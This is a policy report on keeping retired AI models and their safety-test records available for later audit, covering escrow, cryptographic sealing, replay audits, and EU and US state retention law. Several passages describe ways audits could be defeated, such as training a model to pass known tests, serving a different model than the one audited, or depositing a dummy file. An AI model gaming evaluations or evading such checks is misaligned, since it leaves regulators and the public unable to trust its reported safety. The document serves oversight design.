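FDA's *Retention Samples* lists missing samples among the most common findings when inspectors visit testing sites, so an AI rule would need inspections too. The original FDA rule also required enough of each product to repeat all release tests five times, which companies considered excessive. Lachman Consultants' *FDA Lowers the Number of Required BA/BE Reserve Samples in Revised Guidance* (2024) reports that the agency reduced the quantity after twenty years of complaints. An AI rule would do better to start with a modest list of files.

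The comparison fails because a drug-testing firm has the actual tablets, while an outside evaluator of a closed model has only its responses. The FDA can examine the tablets with methods invented after the study. Another difference is that tablets run out, while anyone with access to a file can copy it without limit, so files are easier to preserve but harder to keep secret.

### Depositing the weights and the serving software

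A neutral holder could be a government institute, a university laboratory or a commercial escrow company. The arrangement would have to begin before the shutdown:

1. The developer packs the weights with the serving software, system prompt, filters and settings, and lists the chips they need.
2. The developer publishes a hash of the package and gives the holder an encrypted copy.
3. The holder starts the model on isolated machines and compares its answers with those of the public service.
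4. After the shutdown, a reviewer submits prompts and a test plan. The holder runs them and returns the responses with a signed record.

Placing the model with a third party lets reviewers have earlier runs repeated and ask new questions. An expert witness could remove the misleading sentence from the patient's message and see whether the advice changed. The reviewer has to trust the holder to run the right model and resist pressure from either side. The reviewer also has to trust the developer to have deposited everything, although the comparison with the public service would reveal many omissions.

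Commercial software escrow is the closest precedent. A supplier deposits its source code with an escrow company to protect a customer that depends on the program. The contract lists the events that release the code to the customer, typically the supplier's insolvency or failure to maintain the program. For an extra fee, the escrow company may build the program from the deposit to check that nothing is missing.

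US bankruptcy law supports these contracts. Under section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code, a customer can keep its licence rights when a bankrupt supplier's trustee rejects the contract. This protection extends to supplementary agreements, which can include an escrow agreement. Anthropic has promised to keep its models' weights only for as long as the company exists, and a similar contract could cover the period after that.

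The software escrow practices of testing the deposit and replacing it with each new version would carry over well to models. The release terms would need to change, because developers retire models as a normal part of business and a contract that released the deposit only on insolvency would be useless to most reviewers. Software escrow gives customers the source code so they can maintain the program, but the holder of a model never has to hand over the weights because auditors need only the model's answers.

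It is less clear who would pay. Customers pay for software escrow because it protects their own operations, and few have a similar interest in a model they have stopped using. The holder also needs expensive chips to run the deposited model. A publicly funded institute would therefore probably be a better holder than an ordinary escrow company.

### Sealed weights that stay with the developer

A developer could keep its weights and still limit its freedom to change them. It would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the model at launch, prove periodically that it still had the original file, and accept a duty to run reviewers' prompts on the model.

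*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes the cryptographic tool for the seal, called a commitment. The developer computes

com = Commit(m; ρ)

where m is the model file and ρ is a random number that the developer keeps secret. The published value com must reveal nothing about m, and the developer must be unable to find a second file that fits it. A plain hash would do nearly as well for the weights, since nobody can guess a terabyte of numbers. The random number matters more for a short system prompt, which an outsider could guess and check against a plain hash.

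In that paper's certification workflow, the company sees the audit data before it commits to a model, so a dishonest company could train a model to pass. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the auditor picks the test sequences only after the developer has committed. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* gives example rules for an international agreement, including one that would require developers to commit all saved versions of a model to an independent body without revealing them.

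*Proof of Retention*, another LessWrong post, recommends a way for the developer to show that it hasn't deleted the model. The developer divides the file into small blocks. Every few months, a public random number selects some of the blocks, and the developer proves that it still holds them without disclosing their contents. If 1% of the blocks were missing, a check of 460 blocks would have a 99% chance of detecting the loss (1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰). A check would usually miss the loss of a single block, so these schemes add redundant data from which the developer can rebuild a small number of missing blocks.

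The post argues that this is safer than escrow because it creates no new copies. It also acknowledges that a developer could register and keep a file of zeros instead of the model. An auditor would have to confirm at the start that the file was the real model.

The developer might also use a different model to answer a reviewer's prompts. To guard against this, an observer could watch the run, or the developer could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing the private data in it. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) presents an early system that lets a developer answer an auditor's question about its model and prove that the answer is right. The system, built for image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, hides the model's weights but not its architecture.

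Newer systems handle language models, but not yet at the scale of the leading closed ones. Liang and colleagues can prove a committed model's score on chosen text, such as how well it predicts the next token. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the operations they covered took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second.

*Sable* (2026) presents a system for proving that an answer came from particular weights. Its proofs for three models were 106 to 477 mebibytes each, and an auditor needed 19 to 56 seconds to check one. At that rate, proofs for 1,000 responses would fill 111 to 500 gigabytes and take 5 to 16 hours to check on one processor core. The system is for open-weight models only, and a developer that used it on a closed model would end up publishing the weights.

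So for now, a reviewer of a large closed model would need an observer or would have to trust the developer. A developer that refused to run the prompts could at least face consequences. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, says auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company denies access without good reason.

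| Design | Recomputation and re-scoring | Re-execution and new questions | Whom the reviewer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records with a holder | Yes | No | The evaluator's honesty and the holder's care |
| Weights and software with a holder | Only if somebody also saved the old responses | Yes | The holder, and the developer for a complete package |
| Sealed weights with the developer | Only if somebody also saved the old responses | Yes, if the developer complies | The developer, unless an observer or a proof confirms the run |

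Neither escrow design for the weights preserves the original responses, so a deposit of records is always worth having. It is also the only design that an outside evaluator can start without the developer's help.

### Testing a sealed account by random replay

A reviewer with access to a preserved model can find out whether somebody falsified a test record without repeating the whole test. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies random checks to a related problem, in which a client pays another company to fine-tune an open-weight model and wants to know whether the company did the work it reports.

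The company records every training step, saves a complete checkpoint at regular intervals, and then seals the records with hashes. The auditor picks random steps to check only after the records are sealed, so the company can't prepare those steps specially. For each step, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it, repeats the training from there, and compares the results with the record.

In a trial with a 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers planted two false measurements and one skipped update in a 100-step training run. The auditor drew ten steps to check, and the first seven passed. The eighth, step 35, had a reported update size of zero, but the recomputed size was about 0.085, so the auditor stopped and rejected the run. The check took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. Separate checks aimed at the other two faulty steps found those faults as well.

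A random check can easily miss a rare fault. If k of N records are false and the auditor draws s of them, the chance of drawing at least one false record is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With ten draws from 200 steps, the chance is 5% for one false step and 41% for ten.

Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by checking unusual-looking steps more often. This cut the audit time needed for a 90% chance of hitting a fault by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates. In a test with skipped updates, which did not look unusual, it took 38% longer than purely random checks. The researchers chose the number of checks using the positions of the faults, which a real auditor would not know.

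The same formula applies to the 1,000-request test. Suppose the evaluator invented 10 of the 1,000 responses, and a neutral holder still has the model. If the holder reran 100 requests chosen at random, there would be a 65% chance of including at least one with an invented response. Rerunning 258 would raise the chance to 95%. A mismatch would be convincing only if the model and software reproduced honest responses exactly, so the deposit would have to include software that can do this.

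The auditor in *ReplayAudit* could see the weights and the training data, and a passed audit covers only the steps the auditor checked. The paper did not involve a closed model or a deposit with a third party, but sealing the record first and choosing the checks afterwards would work equally well for stored responses.

### Theft, trade secrets and dangerous capabilities

The best argument for leaving a model's weights with the developer is that a second copy gives thieves another place to steal them from. Brundage and colleagues point out that somebody could carry weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) says it is unclear how well verification schemes would stop auditors from extracting them.

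A holder could reduce the risk by encrypting the weights and dividing the key among several organisations. It could also limit how much data leaves the machine. At 8,000 tokens a minute and four bytes per token, smuggling out a terabyte of weights through the model's text output would take 59 years. A member of staff could still remove a disk, so the holder would also need to guard the building.

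Trade secrets are a more manageable problem because other industries already let outsiders examine confidential material. Companies planning a merger use "clean teams" of people who see the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge could create a conflict. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI audits, including on-site work, confidentiality agreements and dividing sensitive material among auditors. A reviewer who receives only a model's responses learns little more than an ordinary customer could have before the shutdown.

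To measure a model's dangerous capabilities, auditors often need a version without its usual safeguards, so a complete deposit might contain a more dangerous model than the one the public used. It would be reasonable to leave that version with the developer or a government institute that already handles such material, and to deposit only the test records elsewhere. The risk may be somewhat lower by the time a model retires, since freely available models may have caught up with it.

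### Old machines, costs and the wrong model

Software and chips go out of date even when the weights are intact. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 training steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, but only with matching chips and software. The settings and records needed for exact replay slowed training of the 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%. They cite Hawkeye, a method that exactly reproduces one basic operation of Nvidia's graphics chips on an ordinary processor, which might eventually help when the old chips fail. Most safety reviews could do without exact replay, since they check rates rather than the wording of single responses.

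Storage is a minor expense, as the previous section showed, but paying people to audit a model costs far more. Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that a limited audit lasting weeks or a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one $1 million or more. Fully auditing every retired model would be a poor use of that money. The holder could instead store the deposited model and run it only when a court, a regulator, or a researcher with a specific question had a good reason to ask.

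After a shutdown, the hardest objection to answer is that the deposited model may not be the one customers used. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests that a cloud company could compare the hash of the approved weights with that of the weights the developer installs on the cloud company's servers. This check doesn't work when the developer runs the model on its own hardware. According to the paper, an outsider can do little if only the developer has the final weights.

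As a partial substitute, the holder could compare answers by running Miao and colleagues' identity test on the deposit and the public service on the same day. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* also notes that developers may change their systems more often than auditors can examine them. A deposit from launch day might lack a filter that the developer added a month later. The agreement should therefore require a dated log of changes and a new deposit of any part that changed. Filters and system prompts are small, so most updates would not involve moving the weights again.

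### What auditors can obtain now

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The table shows the access they propose for each level and when, as of January 2026, they thought that level would be feasible.

| Level | Typical access to models and records | Feasible |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | API access to several versions, control of some safety filters, and a few internal documents | Already |
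| 2, moderate | Samples of training and testing logs, past incidents, and the ability to remove all safeguards | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | The weights of all models, detailed logs and continuous monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Records that expose tampering, plus inspections at short notice | Possibly late 2027 |

At the second level, auditors would repeat a sample of the company's own tests and use statistical signatures to check that they had examined the model in service. Either result would be useful in an escrow file, and the holder could use the signatures to check the deposit.

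The proposal also asks auditors to document their work well enough for another auditor with the same access to reproduce it. After the model is retired, the second auditor can do this only with a preserved copy. An audit contract could extend access to the tested version for a fixed period after retirement.

They also recommend that companies not view or keep an auditor's test inputs and outputs without the auditor's consent, so that they can't train their models to pass the tests. This is sensible, but it makes independent records more important because the auditor may have the only copy. If the auditing firm closes or loses its files, the evidence would be lost, which is the problem that the FDA's transfer rule addresses.

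In one trial, the privacy software developer OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to test part of the technology for running a model without exposing it. They ran evaluations inside protected areas of Nvidia H100 chips, so that neither side could see the other's confidential material. By January 2026, they had used this setup only on small systems that were not in commercial service.

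That trial protected an evaluation but did not place a retired model with an outside holder. Anthropic's preservation promise doesn't do so either, because the company keeps the weights itself. Private deposits are hard to rule out because developers and evaluators usually work under confidential contracts, and some companies don't disclose who tested their models.

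## What EU law requires developers to keep

The European Union's AI Act covers companies that offer AI in the EU, including American ones. It requires some of them to keep documents for ten years, and it gives regulators broad powers to demand information and test models. But it has no general requirement to keep a retired model running, or even to store its weights.

### The timetable after the 2026 changes

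The Act treats general-purpose models, such as GPT-5, separately from the products that companies build with them, which it calls AI systems. A system is high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, or if it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that is covered by the laws listed in Annex I.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the rules on keeping documents and logs.

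| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Documentation of general-purpose models (Article 53) | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
| Commission's powers to demand documents and test models (Articles 91 and 92) | 2 August 2026 |
| Documents and logs of high-risk systems with a listed purpose (Articles 18, 19 and 26) | 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

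The rules for the listed purposes were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, so the delay is 16 months. That is about the median lifespan of the retired models in Siddiqui's census. A developer could release a closed model and withdraw it before any of these rules applied to the products built on it.

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a company sells a hiring tool before December 2027 and later has to replace the tool's retired model, the replacement might count as such a change. The Act doesn't settle this, and the answer could depend on how differently the two models behave.

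Several well-known models may also escape the documentation rules for general-purpose models. According to Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. OpenAI has already removed GPT-4 from its API and will remove GPT-4.1 and the last version of GPT-4o in January 2027. Unless those models stay on the EU market in some other form, OpenAI may never have to document them. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, five days after the rules began, so they covered it from launch.

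### High-risk systems: ten years for documents, six months for logs

Article 18 makes the company that supplies a high-risk system keep five kinds of documents for national authorities. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* lists them:

- the technical documentation
- the documentation of the company's quality management
- changes approved by notified bodies, the organisations that assess products for the EU
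- those bodies' decisions and other documents
- the company's declaration that the system complies with EU law

The company must keep these records for ten years from the day the system goes on the market. If it withdraws the system after eight years, it must keep them for only two more.

Article 19 covers logs, the records a system makes automatically while it runs. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the supplier must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. Article 26 puts a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system, with the same six-month minimum according to *Record keeping*, a guide to the Act.

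| Article | Who keeps the evidence | What they keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Supplier | Five kinds of documents | 10 years from market launch |
| 19 | Supplier | Automatic logs under its control | 6 months |
| 26 | Deployer | Automatic logs | 6 months |

These periods are easy to confuse. Ku and Siddiqui wrote in an early draft that the Act set a single ten-year period for documents and records, then corrected it. They point out that neither Article 18 nor Article 19 requires the exact model, its weights or its API to remain available. Article 26 doesn't either, and a deployer that uses a closed model through an API has no weights to keep.

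Six months can be too short for the people a decision affects. Suppose a hiring tool rejects an applicant on 10 January 2029, and the applicant complains in September. If both companies kept the logs only for the minimum period, they could have deleted them in July. A regulator could argue that a suitable period for a hiring tool is at least as long as applicants have to bring a claim. That seems a sensible reading of Article 19, but it isn't explicit in the text.

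The logs may also contain less than a reviewer needs. The European Commission's *Article 12* describes them as recordings of "events" that make the system's operation traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. It has no general requirement to save every prompt and response in full. A log could record that the tool scored an applicant 42 out of 100 at 10:15, but not the text the model received.

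Article 25 requires a supplier and the developer to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the supplier needs to comply with the Act. Since the 2026 changes, breaching this duty can lead to a fine. A supplier could use the negotiation to ask for access to test the model after it is shut down, which none of the standard contracts in Facchini's review guaranteed. But Article 25 doesn't mention retired models, and a small supplier may have little bargaining power.

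### General-purpose models: results but not responses

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to document how they trained and tested a general-purpose model and what the evaluations found. On request, they must give this documentation to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. Annex XI sets the minimum contents.

For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, Article 55 also requires developers to evaluate the model and to conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. Annex XI calls for a detailed account of the evaluation methods, criteria, metrics and results, but it does not list the individual responses. A developer that ran the 1,000-request test could record the method and the 3% figure, then delete the responses. A regulator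 could later read the claimed figure but could not recompute it or re-score the responses.

Article 53 requires developers to keep the documentation up to date but doesn't set how long they must keep it. Article 54 requires developers of general-purpose models from outside the EU to appoint an EU representative, who must keep a copy of the Annex XI documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. This covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are American. Mistral is French and needs no representative, so the ten-year requirement in Article 54 doesn't apply to it.

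The representative's copy is useful because it remains available if the developer later decides not to keep its own. However, an instruction to keep a document current does not require keeping every earlier version. If a developer changes a model's filter and updates the test results, a reviewer may need the old results to judge an incident that happened before the change.

Open-weight models are exempt from this documentation duty if their licence is free and open and the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use, unless they are models with systemic risk. The exemption does little harm to later testing because the weights are public.

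The documentation is also mostly for regulators, who must keep what they obtain under Article 53 confidential. Companies that build products on a model get a separate set of information about its capabilities and limits. Article 53 gives an independent researcher, or the expert witness in the earlier medical example, no right to see the documentation.

### Powers to demand documents and test a model

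*Article 91* lets the European Commission demand the documentation prepared under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to check whether a developer has complied. That wording is broad enough to include stored responses, scores and grading rules, if the developer still has them. If a developer doesn't properly supply what the Commission requests, *Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher.

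Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can also test a model itself if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes the access this can involve. The Commission can ask for an API, source code, the weights or the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. It can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have. Its decision can also set a minimum speed, so a developer can't comply by offering a connection too slow for a real evaluation.

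With access to both the API and the hosting infrastructure, the Commission's experts could check whether the model being served matches the one in the developer's safety report. Outside researchers could not do this for any of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied.

The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the Commission is testing. This makes it harder for the developer to tune the model to the tests, but it can leave the Commission and its experts with the only record of the prompts and responses. The implementing rules set no period for keeping them. Experts must keep sensitive information they receive secure and available to the Commission. This duty would be a good basis for an archive, but it doesn't include detailed rules for one.

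### Do the powers reach a retired model?

Neither Article 92 nor the implementing rules mention models that a developer has already withdrawn. Article 92 refers to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", which doesn't limit the power to models still on the market.

The time limits for fines support a broad reading of the Commission's power to test models. The Commission can fine a developer up to five years after a breach ends. Each request for documents or access restarts that period, but the Commission must normally act within ten years in total. If the power to test ended when a model was shut down after 16 months, the Commission could often still fine the developer over a model it had no right to test.

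The broad reading is easier to defend for past compliance than for systemic risk, because a model that nobody can use poses little risk to the public. The systemic-risk ground might still apply if the developer kept running the model for a few customers, or if someone had stolen the weights.

Neither article forbids a developer from deleting a model's weights before the Commission asks for access. If the developer did so, the Commission would have nothing to test. Deleting the weights after a request would be much riskier, because the Commission can fine a developer that fails to provide access.

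The text does not specify whether a developer must restart a retired model for an evaluation. If the weights still exist, though, the developer would have a weak excuse for refusing, because it must not let technical or other constraints seriously impede an evaluation. At the chip prices assumed earlier, a day of server time for a trillion-parameter model costs $576. Getting the old software working could cost more, but probably not enough to justify a refusal by a large AI company.

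### Orders to keep evidence

The 2026 changes also added Article 75a, which could close part of the gap. It lets the AI Office order a company to retain all data and documents the Office considers necessary to check compliance with the Act. The Office can also order access to the company's AI systems and inspect premises in the EU, where it can copy data and seal records. Companies that disobey can be fined.

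This power covers systems that the AI Office supervises, mainly products whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. A national authority would normally supervise a hiring tool that another company builds on an OpenAI model. Exceptions include systems in regulated products and some systems used by the police and courts.

The best time for such an order would be just after a developer announces a retirement. Even the 60 days' notice that Anthropic gives would allow the AI Office time to identify the records it needed. An order sent three years later could preserve only what the company had happened to keep.

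It is unclear whether "data and documents" includes a model's weights. Weights are data in the ordinary sense, and a regulator might need them to check whether the company complied. But the company could argue that the phrase means records about a system, not the system itself. The AI Office could reduce the doubt by naming the weights, system prompt and filters in its order, though a court might still have to decide.

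### The weight of the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out in more detail how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Abraham and Bucknall say its measures cover documentation, monitoring and reporting updates. Joining is voluntary. A developer can rely on the Code to show that it complies with Article 53, while one that stays out has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

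Promises under the Code are therefore firmer than Anthropic's commitment to keep its weights, but weaker than a rule in the Act. The 2026 changes removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through a binding act, and the European Union explained that such codes have "limited legal effect". A developer that follows the Code is not presumed to have obeyed the law. The Commission must assess whether the Code is adequate and publish its conclusion.

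A developer that follows a European harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the legal duties the standard covers. If the EU wants old safety tests to remain checkable, such a standard would be a good place to require developers to keep raw responses, file hashes and exact model identifiers. Developers would then have a legal reason to produce something like the manifest that Ku and Siddiqui propose, rather than doing so only out of goodwill.

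Abraham and Bucknall also criticize current frameworks for often depending on whether a change is "material" or "substantial" without clearly defining either word. A developer could add a filter, decide that the change was minor and leave the old results in its documents. The disclosure triggers they propose are an attempt to define these words.

### A question from the regulator in year five

Suppose an American company releases a general-purpose model with systemic risk on 1 September 2026. Before the launch, it ran the 1,000-request test and recorded that the model answered 3% of the harmful requests. The company announces the model's retirement on 1 July 2027 and shuts the model down on 1 January 2028, 16 months after its release.

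In March 2027, a European company starts selling a hiring tool built on the model. The company switches to a successor just before the shutdown. In March 2031, the Commission receives a complaint that the 3% figure was far too low, and a national authority asks whether the hiring tool discriminated against women in 2027.

| Evidence | Could a regulator get it in March 2031? |
|---|---|
| The developer's documentation, with the 3% figure | Yes, because its EU representative must keep a copy until 1 September 2036 |
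| The 1,000 responses and scores | Only if the developer kept them |
| Conversations from the developer's own chatbot | Only if the developer kept them, perhaps under an order from the AI Office |
| The hiring tool's logs from 2027 | Only if one of the companies kept them |
| The model | Only if the weights and software still exist, and then the Commission might have to argue that Article 92 covers it |

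The hiring tool went on sale nine months before the high-risk rules applied. Articles 18, 19 and 26 would cover it only if its design changed significantly after 2 December 2027. Even if the switch to the successor brought the tool under the rules in mid-December, the six-month minimum for keeping its first logs would have ended in mid-2028. Those logs would also come from the successor, not from the model used to assess applicants earlier in 2027.

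To check the 3% figure, the Commission could read the method and result in the documentation and ask the developer for everything else it had. If the developer did not have the saved responses, the Commission could test the claim only by having the model restarted, and a new test would not show which responses the judge model evaluated in 2026.

The Commission would still have plenty of time to impose a fine. If the developer had broken the documentation rules and the breach ended at the shutdown, the first five-year period would run until 1 January 2033. A formal request for documents in March 2031 would restart it and give the Commission until March 2036.

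An earlier investigation would have had much better evidence. If the developer's documents had left its compliance in doubt, the Commission could have used Article 92 between July and December 2027 to send the same 1,000 requests to the running model. It could also have tested other languages and jailbreaks, and kept the responses itself.

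## What New York, California and Illinois require developers to keep

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, but three states have passed laws on the most capable models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. None requires a developer to keep a retired model or the responses it gave in safety tests. New York's legislature originally required developers to keep detailed test records, but removed that requirement before the Act's start date.

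### The clause New York dropped

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. It required a large developer to record its safety tests and their results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure" (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). The developer had to keep these records, along with its full safety protocol and the date of every revision, for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

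This kind of retention period suits retired models because the last five years start only when deployment ends. For a model deployed for 16 months, the developer would have kept the records for six years and four months. The bill also counted most of the developer's own use as deployment, so the five years would not have started while staff still used a model that customers could no longer access.

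A developer could still arguably have complied with the clause without keeping the model's responses. For the 1,000-request test, that would have meant keeping only the requests, the settings, the grading rule and the 3% result. An outsider could then have repeated the procedure on another model, but could not have regraded the original responses. The clause also required the developer to record the details only "as and when reasonably possible", and gave outsiders no right to see them.

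Governor Kathy Hochul approved the bill on 19 December 2025. According to Davis Polk, a law firm, her approval depended on amendments that would bring the Act closer to California's law. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) replaced the whole article. Hochul signed the final amendment on 27 March, as the law firm Wiley reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

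New York dropped the duty to keep test records. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, checked in October 2026, contains one retention duty, which applies when a developer redacts a document it has to publish. The developer must "retain the unredacted information for five years".

If a developer reports the 3% figure and blacks out a list of the chemistry topics it tested, it must keep the list for five years. But if it never put the 1,000 responses in the document, it has not redacted them, and this clause lets it delete them the next day.

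The amendment also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the New York State Assembly's version of the amendment, creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules. The office may consider extra reporting requirements, including for information after a serious incident. It could probably use this power to request test records that still exist. It is less clear whether the office could order developers to keep those records in advance, because the clause covers reporting and publication but doesn't mention retention.

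### What all three states require

The three laws use the same thresholds. They define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The first version of New York's law instead covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models.

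Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

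Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or substantially modify an existing one. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but only large developers must summarise their risk assessments and the results. A company with $400 million in revenue could therefore release a frontier model without publishing any test results.

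None of the three laws requires a model identifier, so a report could satisfy all of them and still use a label like gpt-5-thinking instead of a snapshot's identifier. Large developers also describe in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A developer that adds a safety filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, therefore has a lot of say in whether it needs a new report.

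| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
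| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| What developers must keep | Redacted information, 5 years | Redacted information, 5 years | Redacted information, 5 years, and audit reports, deployment plus 5 years |

The California column follows the copy of the law in the online archive AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A California State Assembly analysis shows that an earlier draft would have required annual audits from 2030, but the enacted law does not require them.

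SB 53 also took effect after the release of some models that are now being retired. GPT-5 is one of them, so the law did not require OpenAI's safety report on it.

DLA Piper (2026) describes the California and New York laws as an emerging "de facto national standard" for transparency. If developers prepare one set of documents for every state, a strict retention rule in New York might have changed their practice nationwide. New York gave up that possibility for now when it aligned its law with California's.

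### What Illinois auditors may see and keep

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result of the audit.

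Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, which include following its own framework. The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. If the developer committed in its framework to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, the auditor could reasonably ask for the records of that test. But the law does not require the developer to keep the model's raw responses until the audit, or the auditor to run the model.

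A model that lasts 16 months, about the median in Siddiqui's census, should be in service during at least one annual audit. An auditor who doubts a result could then ask to repeat the test before the model is shut down.

The limits on what an auditor can take away are a bigger problem. To protect trade secrets and security, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, require the auditor to work on its premises, and forbid the auditor to retain materials. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their work well enough for another auditor to reproduce it, but a developer in Illinois could make that impossible while complying with the law. Letting the auditor record each file's hash would be a reasonable compromise, because a later reviewer could then check whether the developer had produced the same file.

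The lasting record is the audit report. It must describe the method and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days and sends the redacted copy to the state.

The developer must keep the full report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". It is unclear which model this refers to, because the audit covers a company and not one model. Read literally, the phrase could mean that the five years start only when the company has no frontier model deployed. A developer would probably argue that the five years start when it withdraws the models the audit covered.

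The law doesn't count access for research or evaluation as deployment, so a developer could let auditors test a retired model without extending this period.

State officials may request the report, but the law gives them access only "with redactions". It also exempts any unredacted copy officials hold from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected them to obtain some. A pending New York bill, reproduced in Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*, would require annual outside checks and make developers keep the reports for at least five years. It is clearer about access, since state officials could inspect the unredacted text. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the bill in May 2026, and it has been referred to a committee.

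### When the incident comes to light after the shutdown

Suppose a large developer releases a model on 1 March 2028, reports the 3% figure that day, and shuts the model down on 1 July 2029. On 1 April 2033, police investigating an old chemical attack that killed 60 people discover that the model gave the attackers expert help, and they tell the developer.

The developer would probably have to report the incident even after retiring the model. All three laws cover incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", with no exception for retired ones. But the report can be short. All three states ask for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to attach the conversation or identify the exact version of the model.

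| Record | Who holds it | Minimum period | Available in April 2033? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework and transparency report | Developer | None stated | Probably, since anyone could have saved them |
| Redacted parts of those documents | Developer | 5 years | Perhaps not, if the period began on 1 March 2028 |
| Full Illinois audit report | Developer | Deployment plus 5 years | Yes, until at least 1 July 2034 |
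| New incident report | State agencies | None stated | Yes, but exempt from public records requests |
| The 1,000 responses and scores | Developer | None | Only if the developer chose to keep them |
| Weights and serving software | Developer | None | Only if the developer chose to keep them |

None of the three states requires anyone to be able to run the model. Investigators would have the attackers' conversations, if they survived, and a published summary of the developer's tests. They could not tell from these whether the developer's judge model had marked similar answers as refusals in 2028. The clause New York dropped would have required the developer to keep details of its tests until 1 July 2034.

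Most harm caused by a chatbot would never reach this stage. The earlier medical example involved one patient, far below the threshold of 50 people. It would count only if it fell into another category, such as a loss of control that caused injury. Otherwise, an expert witness in the medical case would get no help from the incident reports.

### New York City's one-year audit

New York City has regulated automated hiring tools since July 2023 under Local Law 144. An employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

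The published summary gives the source of the data, the number of candidates, and the selection rate and impact ratio for each group. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. A reader can check the ratios against the published rates, but cannot see which candidates the tool rejected or why.

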